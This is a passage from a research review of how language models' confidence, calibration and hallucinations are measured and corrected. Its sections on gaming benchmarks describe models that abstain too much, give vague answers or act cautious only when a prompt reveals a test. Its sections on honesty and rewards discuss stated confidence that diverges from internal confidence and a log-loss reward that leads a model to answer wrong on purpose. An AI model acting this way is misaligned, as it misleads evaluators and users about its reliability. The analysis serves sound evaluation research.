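For Fable 5.1 this is 22/32, or about 69%, so when the model didn't give the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are false.

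Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it is at most 46. Given both figures, its accuracy is at most about 49%. Argon abstained or gave only a partial answer on roughly half of the questions or more, and it answered between 2% and 4% of all questions incorrectly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
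| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 2% to 4% | at least 49% | 4% |

(The figures for Carbon follow from its net score and hallucination rate, and add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The hallucination rate doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly, so a model that knows almost nothing can get a low rate by almost always refusing to answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Argon's low rate is still an achievement, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names fewer hallucinations as one reason for the model's high overall ranking.

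The denominator also shrinks as a model learns more. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to all the questions it now abstains on, its accuracy would rise to 78% and its hallucination rate to 100%, although it would make no more errors than before.

The hallucination rate can conflict with the net score. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 40. It maximizes its expected net score by answering all 100 questions, with 84 correct answers and 16 wrong ones for a net score of 68, but its hallucination rate is 16/16, or 100%. If it abstains on the 40 uncertain questions, its hallucination rate is zero but its net score falls to 60.

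Which model is better depends on how much an error costs. Rescoring the same answers with different penalties gives, per 100 questions:

| Penalty | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. The table assumes that neither model's answers would change with the penalty, but Fable 5.1 might abstain more if it were told that each error loses nine points.

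AA-Omniscience doesn't measure calibration. It scores an answer given with 51% confidence the same as one given with 99% confidence, so it can't show how many of Fable 5.1's errors were confident. Counting those errors would require asking the model for a confidence figure with each answer.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam must state their confidence in each answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors describe the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, shows each model's accuracy next to its calibration error, the same root-mean-square measure that Matta and colleagues used.

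The models with the second- and third-highest accuracy on the leaderboard score 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

An always-certain model provides a useful comparison, since its calibration error equals its error rate:

| Place on the leaderboard | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
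| First | 54.8% | 39 | 45.2 |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 53.5 |
| Third | 46.4% | 51 | 53.6 |
| An older model near the bottom | 4.6% | 88 | 95.4 |

The third model is about as badly calibrated as if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. The second model's average confidence must have been within 20 points of its accuracy, which puts it between about 27% and 67%.

Like ECE, this error can fall just because accuracy rises. Scale Labs reports that in the test's first results, models had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10%. The leader's error of 39 is lower mostly because it answers more questions correctly. It is still 86% of what constant certainty would produce at its accuracy, compared with 92% for the older model. The second model's error of 20 is only 37% of the maximum at its own accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain it.

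At 46.5% accuracy, random confidence figures from 0 to 100 would give a calibration error of about 29, and saying 50% every time would give 3.5. The second model does better than random numbers, while o3 scarcely did in Han and colleagues' experiment. But only AUROC or the Brier score could show whether the second model was more confident on the answers it got right.

Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. If it answered every question correctly and still stated 0%, it would have the worst possible calibration error without hallucinating once. The objection is sound for people who ignore confidence figures, since they would still read the false answers. But a program that discards low-confidence answers would discard all of the first model's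 false ones, so a test needs to measure both calibration error and hallucination to cover both kinds of user.

Newer models are more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%, so overconfidence could give it a calibration error of at most 39. As accuracy rises further, errors in the answer key will matter more. The organizers have been correcting the questions for a year in a separate version, HLE-Rolling, partly because they expect that, as models improve, the remaining mistakes in the original test will obscure real differences between them.

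### Choosing the questions

A test can only catch confident errors if it includes questions that models are likely to get confidently wrong. Rare facts are a good source of such questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants what PGGB stands for, they got three invented names, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The right answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

Kalai and colleagues use a simplified model of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, to prove why rare facts lead to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample missed. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training data mentions every capital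 many times.

Good calibration in predicting text doesn't prevent such errors. A base model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365, which is well calibrated, but any date it writes is almost certainly wrong. A good assistant would abstain. In one example from the 2025 paper, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Grouping repeated samples would have revealed the model's uncertainty, but someone who asked once would have seen only a definite date.

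Testers can vary how rare the facts are without looking at any model's answers. Moon drew 50 questions from each tenth of PopQA's range of popularity. If accuracy falls as subjects become more obscure but confidence doesn't, the model is overconfident about rare facts. Huang and colleagues found that high-confidence errors cluster on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visits, which suggests that this will often happen.

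Unanswerable questions are ones for which the necessary information isn't available. Kalai and colleagues give an example from BBQ, a test of social bias, in which two people of different religions run from the scene of a bombing and the question asks which of them probably planted the bomb. The only correct reply is that nobody can tell, so confidence in any specific answer should be close to zero. Web search and larger models won't eliminate such questions, because some facts, such as some people's birthdays, appear in no public record.

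The question "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won only two. "I don't know" is a better answer than an invented year, but it doesn't correct the user's mistake, so graders need a separate category for replies that do. Terven and colleagues point to AbstentionBench, a benchmark that covers both questions with false premises and questions with missing information. Results on ordinary factual questions may not carry over to either kind of question, because recognizing a badly posed question is a different skill from recognizing a gap in one's own knowledge.

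#### Questions that models have already failed

Many test makers keep the questions that current models get wrong, since easy questions can't separate good models from better ones. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs reports that people reviewed an exact-answer question only if several leading models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of over 70,000 submissions passed.

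This filter makes the models used to apply it look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 50%. It gets 50 of the first half wrong and 250 of the second. On a test made only of those 300 questions, its average confidence would be 57% and its accuracy zero, so its ECE would be 0.57, compared with zero on all 1,000 questions.

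A test built from one model's failures also makes other models look overconfident, to the extent that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two calibrated models each have 80% confidence in every answer and are right on 80% of all questions. If they fail independently, the second model is still right on 80% of the questions that the first one failed. If both fail on the same 10% of all questions, the second model is right on only half of the first one's failures, and looks overconfident by 30 points.

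Some of the calibration error in the first results from Humanity's Last Exam must come from the filter. The high errors are therefore weaker evidence than Scale Labs claims in calling them strong evidence of confabulation in all the models it measured. SimpleQA has a similar problem because its makers chose questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models. Removing easy questions from AA-Omniscience may have had a similar but smaller effect.

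Confidence in wrong answers is still a flaw on a filtered test, because an ideal model would have lower confidence on unusually hard questions. The filter also can't easily explain why two models with the same accuracy had calibration errors of 20 and 51, since both answered the same questions. But the absolute calibration error on a filtered test doesn't show how overconfident a model is in ordinary use. To estimate that, testers need a random sample of the questions people ask, or at least a set chosen without using the answers of the tested models or their close relatives.

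### How models can game each measure

Developers tend to improve whatever a benchmark measures, and each of these measures has a cheap route to a good figure:

| Measure | Cheap route | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guess on every question | Share of wrong answers |
| Hallucination rate | Abstain on almost every question | Share of questions answered |
| Net score with one penalty | Learn a single cut-off | Scores at other penalties |
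| Calibration error | State the expected accuracy every time | AUROC, Brier score |
| Success on unanswerable questions | Refuse anything unusual | Similar questions that do have answers |

The most likely side effect of rewarding caution is that a model abstains too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, a model that declined every question would have outscored all four frontier models in the *Nature* paper, though it would be useless. A second run in which the model must always answer shows how many of the declined questions it can get right. GPT-5-mini passed this check because it would have got most of them wrong. A model that declined questions at a 50% confidence threshold, then got 80% of them right when made to answer, would be too cautious.

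Vague answers are another loophole. AA-Omniscience counts partial answers in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not as errors, so a model could lower its rate by answering "in the 1990s" when it has low confidence in the exact year. Such an answer may be honest and useful, or it may be evasive, but it affects the rate the same way. Testers can limit this by specifying how precise an answer must be.

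A more basic problem is that stating the scoring rule reveals that the prompt is a test. A developer could train a model to abstain when the rule is present but keep guessing confidently in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, since people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. In Moon's results, one line about reply length was enough to undo the trained model's caution, so the worry is more than theoretical. A sensible test would include the rule in some prompts, leave it out of others, and vary the wording of both.

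The average over all thresholds is harder to game by misreporting confidence, because both versions of it are strictly proper. Models can still exploit grading errors or memorize the questions. To detect memorization, Scale Labs keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis compares scores on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, the average net scores on AA-Omniscience's public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

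### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in nine reports they reviewed, which covered GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier *GPT-4 Technical Report* did include calibration plots.

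Developers already give confident errors some attention. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as the source of a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Such scores show how often a model bluffs at one confidence threshold, but not whether the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

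Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every leaderboard add a calibration column, and that reviewers treat a missing calibration figure as a flaw in a paper's methods. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra measures will change much while accuracy remains the main score, and would rather change how existing benchmarks grade errors. The two proposals are compatible, but Humanity's Last Exam supports Kalai and colleagues' doubt. Its organizers include calibration on the leaderboard and stress its importance, yet they still rank models by accuracy.

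## Whether a model's stated confidence is honest

A model that states 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time is overconfident, but it hasn't necessarily misreported anything. It may be as sure as it sounds. To find out, one needs three figures for the same questions:

- **Stated confidence:** the number or wording in the model's reply.
- **Internal confidence:** what the model's token probabilities, or the agreement among its repeated samples, imply.
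- **Accuracy:** how often the answers are right.

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy and honest, on the usual definition, if it matches the model's internal confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a test of stated confidence mixes two questions: whether the model registers its uncertainty internally, and whether it states that uncertainty accurately. For example, Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. We can't tell from that comparison whether the models misjudged their own knowledge or exaggerated their confidence.

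Suppose four models answer the same trivia questions and each is right on 60% of them:

| | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples | Accuracy | Log loss of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Honest but overconfident | 95% | 95% | 60% | 1.23 |
| Calibrated, but at odds with its samples | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Overconfident and at odds with its samples | 95% | 60% | 60% | 1.23 |

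The honest but overconfident model sincerely reports 95% confidence when its accuracy is lower. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. The model that states 60% confidence while 95% of its samples agree gives users a reliable number, but the number doesn't describe how consistently it answers. Neither log loss nor any calibration test can detect this kind of dishonesty, because both depend only on stated confidence and accuracy.

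Models do seem to make some honest mistakes, in that they give the same wrong answer when sampled again. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took three more samples for each mistake it checked. All three repeated the original error for four of nine mistakes by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by Claude Sonnet.

### Comparing stated confidence with repeated samples

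The comparison needs only text, so it also works for closed models:

1. Choose questions with short answers and one clearly correct answer each.
2. Send each question at least 20 times in separate conversations, at temperature 1, asking for an answer and a percentage.
3. Group the answers by meaning and compute the semantic confidence as Nakkiran and colleagues do.
4. Average the percentages stated in the largest group. This is the stated confidence.
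5. Subtract semantic from stated confidence for each question.
6. Report the average difference, the average size of the difference, and the rank correlation between the two measures.
7. Grade the answers, and compare each measure with accuracy.

Using the same prompt throughout matters because asking for a percentage can change the answers. With 20 samples, the semantic confidence has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so a 10-point gap on one question could easily be due to chance. The wording of the prompt adds more noise. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, switching between equivalent prompts changed the stated confidence in the same fixed answers by an average of 4 to 8 points.

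The pattern of disagreement gives a clue to its cause:

| Stated | Samples | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Disagree | Low | The model has learned a confident style that hides its uncertainty |
| Low | Agree | Low | The model repeats its best guess but has some separate sign that it is a guess |
| Low | Agree | High | The model hedges too much |
| High | Agree | Low | A misconception, a habit such as favouring one answer letter, or an error in the key |
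| Always the same | Varies | Varies | The percentage is a default and reports nothing |

Agreement on a multiple-choice letter also needs to be checked by shuffling the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found GPQA questions on which every experimenter got the same wrong letter with full agreement, but shuffling the options showed that part of this agreement came from the letter's position.

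The words "high" and "low" in the table shouldn't be treated as fixed cutoffs. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 831 items at a cutoff of 50% and found 90 cases of excessive hedging and 9 of unjustified certainty. Most of that imbalance came from the cutoff, because recalibrated stated confidence never reached 50% in eight of the nine experimental settings. The average difference between stated and internal confidence was almost exactly zero. Recalibration can itself remove a gap between the two, so a test of honesty should use the raw figures.

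Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, made a similar comparison for confidence expressed in words. They split each response into separate claims. A judge model scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and then checked what share of 20 other samples supported it. For a response with N claims, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The score was averaged over levels of internal confidence so that many easy questions couldn't dominate the result. Across 16 models and ten datasets, the models mostly sounded certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. Their average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, and rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions to express uncertainty.

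Those scores are worse than they look. If all levels of internal confidence are equally common, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and one that always conveys 50% confidence scores 0.75, though neither conveys any information about its uncertainty. The correlations are more informative, and average decisiveness was significantly correlated with average internal confidence across datasets and prompts for only two of the 16 models.

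Liu and colleagues found that honesty and calibration were only weakly related, and that improving one could harm the other. One method meant to align confidence with accuracy prompts the model to list relevant facts and reflect on them. It cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

### More confidence in its own answers

An honest report of how likely an answer is to be true shouldn't depend on who gave the answer. Yet GPT-5.2, as described earlier, was more confident in an answer that appeared as its own reply than in the same answer in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran this test more widely on six assistants from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU they asked about all four options in turn. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own, averaged over the six models:

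| Questions | True/False check | Stated percentage | Phrase from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher for answers that appeared to be the model's own, by 0.06 to 0.26 on average. The effect varies widely between models. On MMLU with answer options, stated confidence rose by 1.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

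Only one of the four MMLU options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. Presenting the answers as the user's therefore reduced the overconfidence without removing it.

Sycophancy would have produced the opposite result, since a model that defers to users should trust their answers more than its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model takes the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In this experiment that evidence was false, because the researchers had written the answer into the model's turn, and three of the four options were wrong.

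The two prompts differed in more than the source of the answer: one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the user's version fitted into a single message. These differences could explain some of the effect. But the token probabilities measured in the True/False check also shifted, so the bias isn't confined to what the model writes.

### Whether hedging words follow internal uncertainty

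A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) therefore defined the meaning of each hedging phrase separately for each model, as the model's average internal confidence over all the sentences in which it used the phrase. They measured internal confidence by agreement among samples, and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

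Average internal confidence was nearly the same for every phrase, although internal confidence in individual sentences typically ranged from 0 to 100%. The standard deviation of these averages, as a fraction of their mean, was 0.16 for GPT-5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean is 80%, a figure of 0.08 means that the averages typically differ from it by about 6 points.

The meanings of the phrases also changed with the subject. Liu and Cohan estimated what GPT-5's phrases meant on one part of a dataset. The average error was 11 points when they applied those estimates to another part of the same dataset, and 26 points when they applied them to a different dataset.

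Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but very little from whether they choose "probably" or "possibly".

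Those models had instructions to hedge when uncertain. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted hedging in five recent open-weight models. They posed 142 factual questions, both in full and with the person or thing being asked about left out. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

When a question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time. They answered the rest, and just over half of those answers were wrong. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers to incomplete questions.

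Across both forms, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Sadi and colleagues did not measure internal confidence, so some of the unhedged errors may be honest mistakes. That is less plausible for the incomplete questions, which lacked the information needed to identify the chief the user meant. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

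### How readers interpret the wording

Even when a model chooses its words carefully, readers may disagree about how much confidence they express. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples in which five people each assigned a probability to the same sentence. For "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", their figures ranged from 45% to 65%. For an unhedged sentence about where two people first met, the figures ranged from 70% to 85%.

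When a procedure converts words to numbers with a fixed table, a mismatch of 10 or 20 points may come from the table. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), for example, uses a table in which "almost impossible" stands for 10% to 20%.

The best-known experiment on readers is in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025). The researchers showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants didn't see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers measured from the answer letters or with the True/False check.

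| Model and questions | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers got little of that information. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Mark Steyvers described the result as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" in a UC Irvine announcement (2025).

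In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording. Readers trusted "I am not sure" least, "I am somewhat sure" more, and "I am sure" most. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But when readers answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they were no more accurate than before. They mostly followed the model and knew too little to correct it.

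In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants the opening of a model's reply to a hard geography question and had them choose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Participants relied on emphatically confident replies 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same readers gave less weight to its hedges in Japanese. Multiplying the rate of reliance by GPT-4o's error rate when it sounded certain gives a risk of relying on a wrong answer of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the error rates come from MMLU, not from the geography questions.

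The models in both reader studies date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem probably persists. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, and most of the errors that Sadi and colleagues recorded in 2026 contained no hedge.

### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under these guidelines, models should express uncertainty in conversational language and give numbers only if the user requests them or they would be useful. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should be both calibrated and transparent about their confidence, so the document covers honesty as well as calibration.

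OpenAI's ranking isn't enough to decide when a model should hedge and when it should decline to answer, because whether a hedged answer will be right isn't known in advance. Yona and colleagues favour hedging. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining uncertain questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Hedging would keep those answers available, but it protects users only if they heed it, and the Japanese results show that they may not.

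Yona and colleagues also answer the objection that users dislike constant hedging. A model can flag one doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly.

### Whether a mismatch is dishonest

Calling a mismatch between stated and internal confidence dishonest assumes that internal confidence is what the model believes. Yona and colleagues come close to this view, although they put "believes" in quotation marks. They think "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and they consider reporting this accurately a form of honesty. They argue that a model can learn to do so even when it can't learn which answers are true, because the information is already inside it.

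One objection is that a model can keep repeating its best guess without rating it as certain. Someone asked repeatedly to pick the likely winner of a race can name the same horse every time and still honestly put its chances at 60%. A model that states 60% confidence while 95% of its samples agree may likewise be reporting its estimate correctly. If so, raising its stated confidence to 95% to match its samples would make it overconfident.

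A second objection is that the model may have no single belief to report. Matta and colleagues argue that a confidence figure can represent a coherent belief only if it stays the same when someone rephrases the question or the answer without changing the meaning. In Kim and Kang's results, token probabilities under different prompts fail that test, and the own-answer effect is a similar inconsistency.

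Different measures of a model's confidence can also diverge. In one set of conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on 172 of 200 questions the probability of the answer's text rose while stated confidence stayed the same or fell. This pattern isn't general, since other models behaved differently and Phi-4's stated confidence moved the other way. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least, whether stated confidence looks honest depends on which internal measure it is compared with.

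Other evidence suggests that models fail to express information they have. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was near chance. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signals for correctness and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions. If so, the stated number is more the product of a separate process than a distorted report of the model's uncertainty. But the researchers trained the classifiers on answers they had already graded, so the classifiers' success doesn't prove that the model itself can use the information.

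How many confident errors are honest mistakes also depends on what models represent internally. Some researchers think that models encode which statements are true, and that better methods will extract this information. If they are right, a model could repeat a falsehood in every sample while representing it as false, and the agreement among samples would hide the dishonesty. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers rare facts, because existing truth classifiers generalize poorly to new kinds of questions.

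For most of the mismatches measured so far, "failure of expression" is the better description. The hedging studies found that models' hedging words barely vary with their internal uncertainty, as one would expect from a learned style. Calling a model dishonest would require evidence that it acts on one estimate and states another. Yona and colleagues point to games in which a model gains by using its own confidence as one way to study this. If a model consistently bet as though its answer had a 60% chance of being right but reported 95% to users, and could report 60% when that brought a greater reward, it would be hard to call the 95% a mere failure of expression.

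## Correcting overconfidence

People who see only a model's replies can still correct its confidence scores afterwards. Developers who control the training can also change how the model produces those scores. The remedies below start with those that need the least access. Few of them improve all of accuracy, calibration and the ranking of answers (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures).

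### Adjusting confidence after training

The easiest remedy is to fit temperature scaling or Platt scaling on questions with known answers, as in the before-and-after test, and apply the fitted scaling to new answers. A few hundred questions can be enough. This improves calibration without changing the model's answers, so accuracy stays the same. Platt scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change either.

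Adjusting a model's stated confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same confidence. The RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA stated about 100% confidence in almost every answer, so the best adjustment replaces 100% with the model's accuracy, 63%. This lowers the ECE to about zero and the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.23, but users still see the same figure beside every answer.

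Signals other than confidence may help separate right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from a Mistral-7B assistant, all with at least 95% confidence. The exact confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.66. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.69, and agreement among ten samples did worse, at 0.54. In a similar test, simple classifiers trained on the activations of Mistral-7B models reached about 0.8, but they require access to the weights.

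An adjustment can also fail on new kinds of questions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question but gets only 70% of trivia questions right. An adjustment fitted to the trivia questions turns 90% into 70%. On legal questions, where the model is right 40% of the time, the adjusted confidence is still 30 points too high. On school mathematics, where the model is right 90% of the time, the original confidence was correct, and the adjustment raises the log loss from 0.33 to 0.44.

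### Prompts and separate estimators

Changing the prompt or the way the model picks its words needs no labelled questions, but it removes few confident errors. Huang and colleagues tried five such methods on a LLaMA-3-8B assistant that had made 324 high-confidence errors. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of these errors but kept only 65% of its correct answers. Asking it to check its own answer removed 4.9% and kept 81%. The best method, DoLa, which compares predictions from the network's later and earlier layers, removed 8.3% and kept 97%.

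A separate model can instead read the question and the answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. The original model's answers stay the same, but their ranking can improve, because the estimator can give different scores to answers that had the same confidence. It does need thousands of graded answers to learn from, and what it learns often doesn't carry over to other subjects. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found this when they trained estimators on mathematics and tested them on general reasoning and factual questions. Damani and colleagues had similar results:

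| Estimator | AUROC, familiar → new questions | ECE, familiar → new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on mathematics | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.10 → 0.33 |
| Lee and Lee, answers from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.72 → 0.51 | 0.21 → 0.24 |
| Lee and Lee, answers from Qwen3-8B | 0.83 → 0.57 | 0.20 → 0.24 |

Refitting the scores on some of the new questions could reduce the ECE. It couldn't improve the ranking much, because an AUROC of 0.51 means the estimator's scores contain almost no information about which of the new answers are right. The answer selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, described earlier, also did much worse on NQ-Open, where they hadn't refitted it.

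### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers who can retrain the model can reward it for accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

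reward = c − (q − c)²

This is RLVR's reward minus the Brier score of a single answer. It also equals 2S − 1, where S is the score averaged over all abstention thresholds, from the section on test design.

One might expect a model to exploit this reward by giving answers that are easy to be calibrated about, such as obviously wrong ones with 0% confidence. The following steps show why that doesn't pay:

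1. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].
2. The part in square brackets is the expected Brier score. It is lowest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p).
3. A calibrated answer therefore earns p − p(1 − p) = p².

Because p² rises with p, the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. RLCR encourages the model to state low confidence when it guesses rather than to abstain, since any answer with some chance of being right has an expected reward above zero if the confidence is calibrated.

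Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't take the place of the Brier score here. With log loss as the penalty, a calibrated answer earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p):

| Chance of being right | Reward with Brier score | Reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

An answer with a 50% chance of being correct scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model gives it 0% confidence. If the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct, the model therefore scores higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong one.

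In general, a right answer can receive a larger confidence penalty than a wrong answer given with the same confidence q, and the reward for being correct must always be at least as large as the difference. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. For log loss, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite reward removes the problem. Making a correct answer worth 5 points instead of 1 reduces the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance of being correct.

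Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with log loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and had an accuracy of zero. With the Brier score, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. Log loss does not always cause this collapse, since a log-loss version trained on HotpotQA got 59.5% right. But when they started from the RLVR model and rewarded only calibration, accuracy fell to zero.

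#### Results

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
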